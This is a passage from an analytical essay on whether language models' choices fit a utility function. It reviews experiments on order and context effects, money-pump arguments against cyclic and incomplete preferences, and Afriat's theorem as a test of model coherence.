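An earlier experiment found a similar pattern in online shopping. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models two product pages in a simulated shop and had them add one product to the cart. The models reasoned before each action. The researchers varied the order, the price and other details over 80,000 trials. GPT-4.1 Nano was 89 percentage points more likely to choose a product when it saw that product first, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely. The effect of order was statistically significant in only 4 of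 the 17 models. With new pairs of products that had equal ratings, it was significant in 13, and most of these favoured the product they saw second.

The researchers then set the prices in those pairs equal as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the second product rose from 11 to 47 points, as we would expect if the model chooses by position when price and ratings don't favor either product, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 38 to 24. Thirty people who made the same kind of choices showed an order effect of 4 points, which was not significant.

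Cherep and colleagues also told some models about the customer, for example that "the user is on a tight budget". Those models then chose mainly by the stated preference, and the other attributes had much less effect. The instruction changes what the agent ought to buy, so this shift isn't inconsistent.

### Adding a third option

To measure independence of irrelevant alternatives, Buchanan and Foster first offered two portfolios and then added a third that was worse than both. Their index is 2/(1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in the log-odds between the original two. It equals 1 if the odds stay the same. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a log-odds change of about 2.7, enough to turn a 50-50 choice into a 94-6 one.

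The index partly reflects the overall size of a model's scores. Across the seven open models, the index rises as κ falls, from Gemma 4 (largest κ, lowest index) to Llama 3.1 8B (smallest κ, highest index), with one swap between neighbours. A model that strongly prefers one portfolio can lose 3 points of log-odds and still choose it nearly every time, but its index will be close to 0.1. So a low index doesn't mean that the third option often reverses which portfolio the model favours. Such a reversal would violate Sen's condition α, whereas a change in odds alone affects only the strength of a preference.

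The requirement of constant odds comes from the psychologist Duncan Luce, and Debreu objected to it in 1960. In the version of his counterexample that transport economists use, a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus. If a blue bus starts running on the same route, constant odds require the commuter to take each option a third of the time. But someone who doesn't care about the colour of a bus should still take the car half the time. A change in the odds can therefore be reasonable when the new option closely resembles an old one.

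Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested both situations in a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. They studied Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. The task was to classify short texts, for example by identifying the purpose of a message to a bank. These questions have correct answers, so the results show how the list of options affects choice probabilities but not what Jev prefers.

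In 299,463 calls, the researchers tracked the log-odds between the correct label and its strongest rival as other options were added. They measured the shifts on texts where both labels had at least a 5 per cent chance, about a quarter of the total. Every kind of added option changed the log-odds, typically by 0.20 to 0.52 after allowing for random variation between runs. Even an option from an unrelated subject, which received at most 0.1 per cent of the probability, shifted them. With 255 options, the typical shift reached about 1, enough to move a probability of 0.70 down to 0.46 or up to 0.86.

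The top answer was much more stable. In the banking data, adding one option changed it for 5 to 6 per cent of all texts, compared with 1 per cent when the researchers repeated the question. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer changed it for 15 per cent, but the model may have switched to the paraphrase itself in some of these cases, which would not violate condition α.

The paraphrase corresponds to Debreu's blue bus. On average, Jev gave the correct label a probability of 0.656 before the paraphrase was added and 0.640 after, whereas constant odds would have implied about 0.49. Jev therefore treated the paraphrase largely as a substitute for the wrong answer, but not as equivalent to it, since the paraphrase received only about a third of their combined probability.

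Rajput and colleagues removed the effect almost entirely by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option, but picking the option with the highest probability of "yes" was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than choosing from the list. They also tested a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, with all the options in its prompt, which is closer to how researchers usually elicit preferences. Adding one option typically shifted its log-odds by 0.7 to 1.1. For most kinds of added option, this was more than twice the shift in Jev's log-odds.

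### Prices that should agree

The form of the answer is also part of the context, as the experiment with a "No preference" option showed. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, compared two ways of asking for a price. They gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a short description of a person's preferences about flights, apartments or hotels. In one version, they asked for the most this person would pay for an item. In the other, they listed two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the two.

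Suppose the model estimates that the person would pay up to 400 dollars for a flight listed at 300, and up to 350 for another listed at 200. The first flight is then a gain of 100 dollars and the second a gain of 150. The person should therefore be indifferent between the flights if the second one's price rises by 50 dollars. If the model, asked directly for this price rise, answers 20 dollars, the two methods disagree by 30.

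The researchers asked each question 15 times and compared averages, so random variation in single answers does not count as inconsistency. Depending on the model, the two methods differed significantly in 42 to 88 per cent of 48 comparisons. The researchers also fitted dollar values to all the answers in each set of questions. The remaining error was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the average price for flights and apartments, and 18.9 to 44.9 per cent for hotels. The hotel questions had a different structure, with only three rooms at three prices each, which may explain the larger error.

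This test is much stricter than Debreu's, because a utility difference of 50 must mean exactly 50 dollars. It also assumes that each extra dollar of price subtracts one unit of utility. Someone who minds each extra dollar more as the price rises violates that assumption, but can still have complete, transitive and continuous preferences. The models were also estimating another person's preferences, so their answers may not reflect their own.

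In the ordinal results, the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in 1 to 6 of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. Each of these disagreements is a cycle in the pooled test. In the remaining comparisons, the methods either agreed on the better offer or left the order uncertain.

Ford and colleagues also checked whether answers to the second kind of question were consistent with each other. The price change from offer a to offer c should equal the change from a to b plus the change from b to c. This equality failed in 6 to 69 per cent of comparisons, and for every model it failed less often than the comparisons between the two methods did. Clear reversals were rare, at most 4 in 96. A separate function for each kind of question would therefore fit better than a shared one, but it still would not reproduce the stated prices exactly.

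### Which preferences survive

Much of this evidence is consistent with a new context shifting the difference between a model's scores for two options. Suppose the score for x exceeds the score for y by d, and the context adds e to that difference. Any nonzero e changes the strength of the preference, but the ranking reverses only if e is negative and its magnitude is larger than d. In the portfolio experiment, the average size of the corrected log-odds was 6.1 for pairs with an obviously better option, 4.2 for trade-offs and 1.8 for near-ties. As the gap narrowed, position decided more of the choices.

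We should then expect a change of context to alter rankings of similar options but not of very different ones. Most models rank lives, money and debts consistently, as well as major world events and portfolios where one is plainly better. Rankings of lives in different regions, or of different animals, depend much more on the context. There are exceptions in both directions. Claude's ranking of debts changed even though the sums were far apart, while Gemma 4 kept nearly the same trade-off between return and risk under three wordings.

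Strengths of preference are less reliable than rankings in every domain where researchers have measured both. A claim such as "this model values a life in one country at ten lives in another" therefore needs to state the context in which it was measured, while a ranking such as "this model prefers saving a life to receiving a thousand dollars" is much more likely to hold across contexts.

A single utility function for all contexts is thus a good approximation of the broad ranking but is wrong in the details. It is less clear whether each context has its own exact function. The portfolio choices come close to fitting one, but Wasson and colleagues found cycles in 40 per cent of their sets of moral choices, even though the order and block of sentences stayed the same within each set.

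Trhlik and colleagues released 20 answers for every pair in every context, which could help to settle this. A researcher could keep only the pairs where at least 18 of the 20 answers agree. If each answer were a fair coin toss, only two or three of the 6,125 combinations of pair and context would pass that filter. A cycle among the remaining choices within one context would rule out a utility function for that context. If no context contained a cycle, a cycle that combined choices from different contexts would show that the contexts need different functions.

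## Intransitive choices and the money-pump argument

If a model chooses in a cycle, no utility function fits its choices. According to coherence arguments, the model will also lose something by choosing this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues this in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) with the example of a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The diner pays a cent to swap a mushroom slice for a pineapple one, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, and ends up with the original slice and one cent less. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had earlier applied the idea to machines in a talk, *agi 08 talk the basic ai drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009). He argued that any agent that doesn't behave as if it maximises expected utility can be exploited, losing resources with no compensating benefit by its own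 values.

### The premises

As a prediction about AI, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If an agent does not choose as if it maximised expected utility, there is some situation in which it will accept a sure loss.
2. Capable agents do not accept sure losses.
3. So capable AI agents will choose as if they maximised expected utility.

Premise 1 is a claim in decision theory that a proof could settle. Premise 2 is a forecast of what developers will build and what training will produce. The conclusion follows only if both premises cover the same situations. The sure loss in Premise 1 is only possible, and the agent may never meet the situation that produces it. Premise 2 therefore has to be much stronger than a forecast that capable agents seldom waste money. It has to be that they would avoid sure losses in every possible situation, including those that never come up in training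 or use.

Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and says that his examples are intuitive arguments, not proofs. He claims only that an advanced machine would look at least approximately coherent to us if we could not see cycles in its choices. Current models don't meet that condition, because researchers can see cycles in theirs. In a related objection to Omohundro, *AI prediction case study 5* argues that even if every other kind of agent is exploitable, it doesn't directly follow that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximiser. Omohundro accepted that real agents can only be approximately rational.

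### Losing three dollars

Suppose an agent has the preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A and holds A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and one dollar. The agent prefers C, so it pays. The trader then offers B for C and a dollar, and finally A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts both times. It now holds A again and is three dollars poorer, and the trader can start over.

The agent ends up worse off by its own preferences, even though each trade gave it something it preferred to what it had. It prefers A to A with three dollars less, and it could have kept A without paying anything.

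The trades work only if each preference is strong enough that the agent will pay a dollar to act on it. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) is the fullest defence of such arguments. It assumes that whenever a rational agent prefers X to Y, it would still prefer X with some loss attached, perhaps a tiny one. This assumption resembles Debreu's continuity but is much weaker, since it concerns only small changes in one thing the agent cares about, such as money. If the agent won't pay even the smallest coin, the trader can instead ask it to accept a small chance of losing one.

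### An agent that sees the trades coming

An agent that knows the trader's whole plan can avoid this loss by reasoning backwards. At the third offer it would pay to get A back, because it prefers A to B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A and three dollars less, while refusing would leave it with C and one dollar less. It prefers the latter, so it would refuse. The first offer is therefore a choice between keeping A and paying one dollar for C. The agent pays the dollar and stops trading. It ends with something it prefers to what it started with, so the trader has not exploited it.

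Gustafsson accepts this and uses a different series of offers, the Upfront Money Pump, which works against an agent with foresight. The agent again holds A and knows all the offers in advance. Trading ends as soon as the agent accepts an offer.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It keeps A and pays one dollar | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | It swaps A for B | It gets offer 3 |
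| 3 | It swaps A for C | It keeps A and pays nothing |

The agent would accept offer 3, because it prefers C to A. Refusing offer 2 therefore means getting C, and since the agent prefers B to C, it would accept offer 2. Refusing offer 1 therefore means getting B. The agent would rather pay one dollar for A than get B, so it accepts offer 1, even though it could have kept A for free.

If the agent's preferences don't depend on how much money it has, the trader can raise the price by adding three offers before the others: A for two dollars, then B for one dollar, then C for one dollar. By the same reasoning, the agent now pays two dollars at the first offer. Each further set of three offers adds a dollar, and Gustafsson describes a version that costs the agent more than a million dollars.

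### Sticking to a plan

The agent could escape the money pump by deciding at the start to refuse all three offers and sticking to that plan. Gustafsson considers several ways it might do so. The plan requires it to keep A at offer 3, although it prefers C. Gustafsson regards it as irrational for the agent to do this against its own preference. If the agent changes its preferences so that it now prefers A, they are no longer cyclic, which concedes the point. It might instead bind itself so that it cannot accept later offers, but the original situation did not include that option, and a trader could charge for it.

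The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposes that agents with cyclic preferences should, where possible, avoid any option that may lead to a result they would not have picked from everything available at the start. Such an agent refuses offer 1, because it would never pick "A minus a dollar" when A is available. Gustafsson describes another money pump that works on this agent. The agent holds a ticket that will give it A, B or C with equal probability, and it can pay one dollar now to end all trading. If it refuses, the trader waits for the draw and then charges two dollars to swap whatever the agent won for the thing it prefers: C for A, A for B, or B for C. The agent knows that it would accept. Refusing would therefore leave it with the same equal chances of A, B and C but two dollars less, so paying one dollar now is better. Ahmed's rule doesn't help, because both of the agent's expected results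 are worse than keeping the ticket for free.

Gustafsson's replies are persuasive about rationality, but they give less support to the prediction about AI. Ahmed points out that even if his agent is irrational, it keeps its money in the Upfront Money Pump. Gustafsson rightly answers that this is irrelevant to whether cyclic preferences are rational. But premise 2 is only that capable agents avoid losses. A developer could give a system with cyclic preferences a rule against paying for what it can keep for free. The system would then avoid the loss while still choosing in cycles elsewhere, and no utility function would fit its choices.

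### The rest of expected utility

An agent whose preferences contain no cycles can still violate expected utility theory. The independence axiom says that if an agent prefers X to Y, it should also prefer a gamble that gives X with some probability, and Z otherwise, to the same gamble with Y in place of X. Yudkowsky illustrates a violation with an example adapted from the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain 1 million dollars to a 90 per cent chance of 5 million. Many also prefer a 45 per cent chance of 5 million to a 50 per cent chance of 1 million. The second pair is the first pair preceded by a coin toss in which heads means winning nothing, so anyone who holds both preferences violates the axiom.

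A trader can use a switch with two positions, one for each prize in the first pair. Before the coin toss, the person pays a cent to move the switch from the certain million to the chance of 5 million. If the coin lands tails, the person pays another cent to move it back. The person has then paid two cents for the same prize they would have had by leaving the switch alone.

Each axiom therefore needs its own pump. Gustafsson defends completeness, transitivity and independence this way, although the pump against incomplete preferences is more contested. For the Archimedean axiom, which he calls continuity, he finds only something close to a pump. An agent that ranks lives above any amount of money will pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small chance of saving a life. The agent will almost certainly get nothing for the money, but the loss is not guaranteed. Gustafsson allows that an infinite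 difference in value might justify paying. So even if every pump succeeds, the case for expected utility is weakest at the Archimedean axiom, which rules out rankings such as "lives first, then dollars".

### Whether anyone offers the trades

Few people meet a trader who knows their preferences and has a series of offers ready. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom they meet. He says his argument does not aim to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. But the likelihood matters for premise 2, because neither training nor competition will remove preferences that would lose money if nobody offers the trades.

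Inconsistent choices can cause losses even without a trader to exploit them. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will waste a lot of time taking taxis between them. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator with a fixed budget who wants to save as many lives as possible. If the administrator buys a transplant that saves one life for $1 million and turns down a dialysis machine that saves three for $100,000, the hospital could have saved more lives with less money. A system that plans routes or budgets will face such choices every day.

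Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument that advanced AI will avoid exploitation and must therefore act as if it maximised expected utility. He concludes that the argument fails, but thinks how it fails is instructive about how to model advanced AI. Coherence arguments may still describe a pressure on AI systems, even if they don't settle how those systems will behave. Grace (2021) defends this weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, against Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the pressure acts only on entities with preferences that their own choices could thwart.

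Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, penalizes cycles when the task involves a budget or a deadline. A model that undoes and redoes the same step finishes later and gets less reward. But such training doesn't penalize a model for choosing in a cycle among the kayak, the horse and the storage. We should therefore expect training to remove cycles mainly among options that affect the reward. The model would then be coherent about some things and not others, and a single utility function could not represent all its choices.

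### A cycle in the data is not a series of trades

Researchers usually collect a model's choices in separate conversations, so the model doesn't remember one answer when it gives the next. The three answers that make up a cycle involve no trade, and in many experiments no trade would be possible. For example, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek ranked an insult, a public vow and an interrupted speech in a cycle when judging which was worse, and these are not things they could trade.

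If a company used a model without memory to approve purchases, a trader could still exploit the model by keeping track of the swaps while the model treated each one as new. The company would lose money, but this would not be a money pump in the philosophers' sense. Rabinowicz describes the exploiter in such arguments as someone who doesn't know more than the agent. Here the trader remembers the earlier swaps and the model doesn't, so the loss may show only that the model lacks information.

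If the model does remember the earlier trades, they are part of its context, and its next choice may differ from the one it made in a fresh conversation. It may detect that it has held this option before. People seem to do something similar. Gustafsson cites an empirical finding that they don't let anyone money-pump them indefinitely.

A model that favours each step of a cycle 55 per cent of the time won't reliably pay for each swap. Suppose a price of one cent doesn't affect its answers. If a trader offers it 100 swaps in the direction of the cycle at a cent each, it will pay about 55 cents. It will pay about 45 cents for 100 swaps in the opposite direction, and a model that chooses at random will pay about 50 cents either way. Most of the loss comes from noise, so a model with a utility function and noisy answers would lose money too. Only the 10-cent difference between the two directions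 is due to the cycle. If the price is large enough to affect the answers, the cycle may stop mattering. In the logit model, a probability of 0.55 corresponds to a log-odds of 0.2, so a price that lowers the log-odds by more than 0.2 makes the language model refuse most swaps.

A fair test would describe the whole Upfront Money Pump in one prompt. The options could be small jobs that the model then has to do, such as sorting words or converting temperatures, with ten extra items to convert in place of money. The researcher would first find three jobs that the model ranks in a cycle, with each preference strong enough to hold despite the ten extra items, and three that it ranks without a cycle as a control. If the model accepts the first offer only when its preferences are cyclic, the pump works. If it refuses all three offers, it has kept A over C, contrary to its separate answer about that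 pair. Either it is sticking to a plan, or seeing the full list of offers has changed its preference.

Andrews describes work by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025), who built money pumps from language models' answers and observed that such pumps can directly exploit intransitive preference orderings. They also used inconsistent probabilities to construct Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) studies Dutch books in detail for forecasts. A pump built from a model's stated ordering shows that the ordering would permit a loss, but how much the model would actually lose depends on its memory, its foresight and the strength of its preferences.

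Chadwick and colleagues also proposed a repair that processes the model's outputs to remove the inconsistencies. A company could sell the combined system as a coherent agent, although the model inside it would still choose in cycles. Someone who tests only the finished product might take its coherence as support for premise 2, but the coherence would come from a correction that the developers added because they knew about money pumps.

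### What present cycles say about the prediction

Cycles in today's models show that a system can be useful, and very capable in many respects, without having a utility function over everything researchers ask it about. They don't refute a prediction about more capable models. For that prediction, how the rate of cycles changes with capability matters more than the rate in any one model.

The evidence is mixed on whether models' choices become more coherent as the models improve. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in models with higher test scores, and Tak and colleagues found that models complied better with the axioms when they reasoned in writing. Andrews cites work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which later generations of models departed less from rational choice than earlier ones. He also cites stress tests by Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) in which substantial incoherence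 remained, and he considers the strength of the trend contested.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* suggests that the answer depends on the kind of task. The study gave several families of models experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Advanced large models often answered rationally in tasks about beliefs, but in tasks about preferences, answers became more human-like as models became larger or more advanced. People also violate the axioms, so a model that resembles them more closely may move away from expected utility. The preference tasks are more relevant to coherence arguments, which are about choices, and the trend in those tasks goes against the prediction.

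Even if cycles became steadily rarer as models grew, the reason might be that larger models are better at telling similar options apart, or at recalling which of two things people usually rank higher. The coherence argument implies more specifically that cycles should disappear first where they hurt the model's performance in training. A researcher could test this by taking one model before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with budgets, and counting cycles both among options that affect the budget and among hypothetical outcomes. If cycles fell equally in both groups, pressure to avoid losses would be a poor explanation, unless the training had taught a general habit of consistency.

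### Afriat's theorem as a test

Andrews proposes to measure coherence directly, and to train for it if developers want more. His method uses representation theorems, which state exactly when some objective fits an agent's behaviour. Debreu's theorem is of this general kind, but it requires the agent's whole preference relation. Afriat's theorem gives such a condition for a finite set of choices from budgets.

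In each question, the model gets a list of prices and a budget, and chooses a bundle of goods. If it picks bundle x when it could have afforded bundle y, it reveals that x is at least as good as y. If y cost less than the budget, x is strictly better, since the model could have bought y and had money left for more. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids any cycle of these comparisons that contains a strict one. Afriat proved that choices satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some continuous, increasing and concave utility function. Concave means roughly that mixtures are at least as good as extremes.

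Suppose a model has 10 dollars to spend on coffee and tea:

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Model buys | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $1 | $2 | 2 coffees, 4 teas | $8 |
| Day 2 | $2 | $1 | 4 coffees, 2 teas | $8 |

The model's choice on day 1 reveals a strict preference for the tea-heavy bundle, and its choice on day 2 reveals a strict preference for the coffee-heavy one. This violates GARP, so no such utility function fits. The model also wasted money, even with no trader involved. Buying the coffee-heavy bundle on day 1 and the tea-heavy one on day 2 would have given it the same drinks in total for 16 dollars instead of 20.

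Afriat's theorem also gives a way to compute the answer. Write xₜ for the bundle chosen in question t and pₜ for the prices. The choices pass if there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of questions s and t,

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ (cost of xₛ at prices pₜ − cost of xₜ at prices pₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle chosen in question t, and λₜ is the value of an extra dollar. In the example, both cost differences are 8 − 10 = −2, so the inequalities would make each bundle's utility lower than the other's, which is impossible.

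Andrews needs a training penalty that shrinks gradually as choices improve, and he suggests 1 minus the critical cost efficiency index. In the example the index is 0.8, so the penalty is 0.2, because the contradiction disappears once we count a bundle as affordable only if it costs at most 80 per cent of the budget. If the model always spends its whole budget and answers each question independently, drawing the prices at random ensures with probability one that the penalty is zero only when the choices satisfy GARP.

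The procedure doesn't need people to supply correct answers, and a developer can generate as many questions as needed. Andrews would describe the same problem in several wordings and penalise contradictions between them, but keep the role the same within each batch, since an economist and a grocery shopper may reasonably want different things. He cites a study by Wen (2025) in which assigning models expert personas substantially reduced their compliance with GARP. GPT-3.5's near-perfect scores came from tests with only two goods and relatively few budgets, so tests with more goods and budgets may reveal more violations.

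Afriat's theorem covers bundles that have prices. For unlike outcomes such as a kayak and a horse, the finite substitute for Debreu's theorem is still to search for cycles in pooled choices. Neither test shows that an agent maximizes expected utility. For that, Andrews suggests a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. It applies when an agent divides money among claims that pay out in different circumstances, such as rain or sunshine, and determines whether one set of probabilities and one concave utility function explain all the agent's choices. This kind of test would be the most direct check of what the coherence argument predicts, but according to Andrews, nobody appears to have run one on language models.

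### What a trained pass would show

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) has since taken up the idea of training, using a method that pits a model against bettors of limited ability. It notes that Andrews ran no training experiments. If such penalties work, developers may soon have models that pass every transitivity test researchers can think of.

Those passes would be weak evidence for premise 2, that coherence comes from capability because capable agents avoid losses. If a developer penalises incoherence directly, a pass shows only that the penalty worked. The model would still be coherent on the tested choices, so whatever follows from having a utility function would apply to it. But the pass would be no evidence about models trained without the penalty.

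The penalty also would not determine the model's objective, and Andrews stresses that a coherent model may have a terrible one. A model that always spends its whole budget on the same item satisfies GARP, because its choices maximise the quantity of that item, whether the item is the first in a fixed list of goods or the most harmful one.

Models that become more coherent without being trained to would be better evidence for the premise. Andrews cites one example, in which Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward models for predicting events correctly. The models' probabilities also became harder to exploit with bets, although the training did not target consistency. A similar experiment for preferences would train a model to run a shop or manage a project, with profit or completed work as its only reward, and then test whether its choices among goods it has never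 traded form fewer cycles. Developers who adopt Andrews's penalties would need to train some comparable models without them to keep that experiment possible.

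## Incomplete preferences and the coherence arguments

Suppose a model prefers a kayak with 100 dollars to the kayak alone, and has a preferential gap between a horse and each of these options. It starts with the kayak and the money. A trader offers the horse in exchange, and the model accepts, since it has no preference between the two. The trader then offers the kayak alone for the horse, and the model accepts again. It has lost 100 dollars, though neither trade went against its preferences.

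Unlike an agent with cyclic preferences in a money pump, the model could have refused either offer without acting against any preference, and one refusal would have prevented the loss. The literature is divided on whether a merely possible loss is a reason to have complete preferences. This matters because an agent with incomplete preferences cannot be an expected-utility maximiser.

### What the cited theorems assume

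Writers on AI often cite theorems to support the coherence argument. Thornley (2023) checked these theorems in *There are no coherence theorems* and found that none of them shows that an agent is liable to an avoidable loss unless it chooses as if it maximised expected utility.

| Result | What it concerns | Mentions avoidable loss? | Assumes complete preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | When preferences fit expected utility | No | Yes |
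| Cox's theorem | When degrees of belief behave like probabilities | No | Not about preferences |
| Dutch book arguments | Which degrees of belief permit a sure loss from bets | Yes | Not about preferences |
| Complete class theorem | Which policies no other policy beats | Yes | Yes |

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that avoiding losses leads to complete and transitive preferences, but it can't show this because it assumes such preferences. A policy is dominated if another does at least as well in all circumstances and better in some. Under the theorem, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of nonzero probabilities to all possible circumstances.

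The claim seems to have begun with Omohundro's 2007 version of the argument. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooks completeness and so treats a relation without cycles as a ranking. For example, the preferences involving the kayak and the horse have no cycles, but no utility function represents them.

Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments and offered his own small theorem about an agent that has a price for switching between any two situations. If the agent would pay to go from the first to the second and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to return to the first. Otherwise, a trader can take its money and bring it back to where it started. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it only excludes cycles, and Shah agreed that it assumes completeness by giving the agent a price for every switch. They agreed about the mathematics but still disputed whether an informal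 summary that leaves out completeness is an error.

The omission also affects the arguments for the other axioms. Gustafsson assumes completeness in his money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity, so they don't apply as they stand to an agent with gaps in its preferences. But an agent with a cycle of strict preferences can still be exploited.

### A rule that avoids the loss

Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once the model has given up the kayak and 100 dollars for the horse, it may keep the horse but may not trade it for the kayak without the money. Under this policy, the model ends up with either the horse or the kayak and the money, and it prefers neither to the other.

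The policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the coming offers and reasons backwards from them. Suppose an agent turns down X and then has to choose between Y and Z. It prefers Y to Z, but Y is worse than X, so the policy requires Z. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X. An agent that foresaw this choice would therefore have taken X. An agent that doesn't know the coming offers can still lose, but Thornley argues that we should then blame its ignorance and not its preferences.

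This policy is easier to defend than the plan an agent with cyclic preferences uses to avoid the Upfront Money Pump. That plan goes against one of the agent's preferences, while an agent with a gap only has to choose between options its preferences don't rank.

### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson nevertheless considers the money-pump argument for completeness compelling. He relies on a principle of precaution to turn a possible loss into a forced one. Roughly, you should stop now if going on might leave you with something worse than you can have now and cannot leave you with anything better. The following offers show how such a principle can produce a loss. Accepting an offer ends the series, and the agent has a gap between every kayak option and every horse option.

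| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kayak | It gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Kayak with a 100-dollar fee | It gets offer 3 |
| 3 | Horse | It gets offer 4 |
| 4 | Kayak with 100 dollars | Horse with a 100-dollar fee |

At offer 4, the agent might choose either way. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with the horse minus a fee and could not bring anything better than the horse, so precaution makes it accept offer 3. At offer 2, it might then take the kayak and pay the fee, or go on to get the horse. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave it worse off than with the kayak and could not leave it better off, so it takes the kayak, even though it could have had the kayak and 100 dollars.

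The principle is plausible for an agent that can't predict its own arbitrary choices. But an agent that follows Thornley's policy can predict them well enough to know that it won't accept the kayak with the fee after refusing the kayak, or the horse with the fee after refusing the horse, so continuing carries no risk.

Thornley's policy doesn't fully solve the problem. At offer 1, the agent hasn't turned anything down yet, so the policy allows it to take the plain kayak and miss the 100 dollars. To avoid this, the agent has to compare whole plans before it starts.

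### Petersen's formal version

Petersen (2023) supplies such a rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. At each step, the agent rules out any plan still open to it that is worse than another open plan. It may then pick any remaining plan, provided no plan open to it earlier was better.

In the trader's original two offers, the agent has three plans, which end with the kayak and 100 dollars, the horse, or the kayak alone. The kayak alone is worse than the kayak and 100 dollars, so the agent rules out that plan at the start. If it swaps for the horse, its only options at the second offer are the horse and the kayak, and neither is worse than the other. The rule still excludes the kayak, because the kayak and 100 dollars were available earlier. In the series of four offers, the only plans left after the first comparison end with the horse or with the kayak and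 100 dollars, so the agent refuses offer 1.

Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. The proof assumes only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity. The result also holds when chance affects the outcome. If the agent picks its favourite plan again at each step, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This restriction isn't needed if the agent reasons backwards from the end.

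An agent that can plan and remember can therefore avoid losses without complete preferences, but its choices will depend on the past. To avoid a loss, an agent that gave up the kayak and money for the horse must refuse the kayak alone, while an agent that received the horse as a gift may accept it, even though both have the same options and preferences. Someone who thinks that a rational choice depends only on what is still available will object. The agent's choices are also harder to predict, because we need to know its history as well as its options. But when its preferences leave a choice open, the memory of a better offer seems a more sensible basis for deciding than a coin toss.

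### A gap as a divided committee

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, interprets such dependence on the past by modelling the agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can each veto a change. Suppose one member likes kayaks best, the other likes horses best, and both like money. Both accept an extra 100 dollars with the kayak, but one of them vetoes any swap between the kayak and the horse. This model is the multi-utility representation plus a rule that the agent keeps what it has when the members disagree.

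The committee never loses 100 dollars to the trader, because it vetoes the first swap. But it can miss a gain if it votes on one swap at a time. If it holds the plain kayak, and a trader offers first the horse for the kayak and then the kayak with 100 dollars for the horse, it refuses the first swap and never gets to the second. It would accept both if it considered them together.

Wentworth's main example of a real system like this is a financial market. Traders can't easily drain money from a market, but the market as a whole generally has no utility function, because its behaviour depends on how past trades have distributed wealth among its members. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker argues that competition removes systems that others can drain of resources but puts no similar pressure on systems whose preferences depend on their history. The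 other speaker expects sufficiently capable AI systems to take free gains as well as avoid being drained.

That reply leads to the most serious argument against lasting gaps. Wentworth and David Lorell later argued, in *Why Not Subagents?*, that the members of such a committee would gain by making a contract. Suppose one of two offers will arrive tomorrow, each with probability one half. Offer 1 would raise the first member's utility by 3 and lower the second's by 1, and offer 2 would do the reverse. The committee can adopt one of four plans today:

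| Plan | Expected gain, first member | Expected gain, second member |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only offer 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only offer 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept either offer | 1 | 1 |

If the two members wait until tomorrow, one of them will veto whichever offer arrives. Both do better if they agree today to accept either offer. The committee then chooses as if it maximised the sum of their utilities, so the gap in its preferences no longer affects these choices.

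The argument also applies to a single agent whose preferences this committee represents. That agent would strictly prefer the last plan to the first, but it would have no preference between the last plan and either of the two in the middle, so the argument doesn't single out one utility function. For example, accepting only offer 1 fits an agent that gives the first utility at least three times the weight of the second.

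### Does the agent act as if it had filled its gaps?

An observer can describe the agent's later choices with a single utility function, whichever of the three remaining plans it adopts. Wentworth similarly objected, in the discussion under Petersen's article, that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete.

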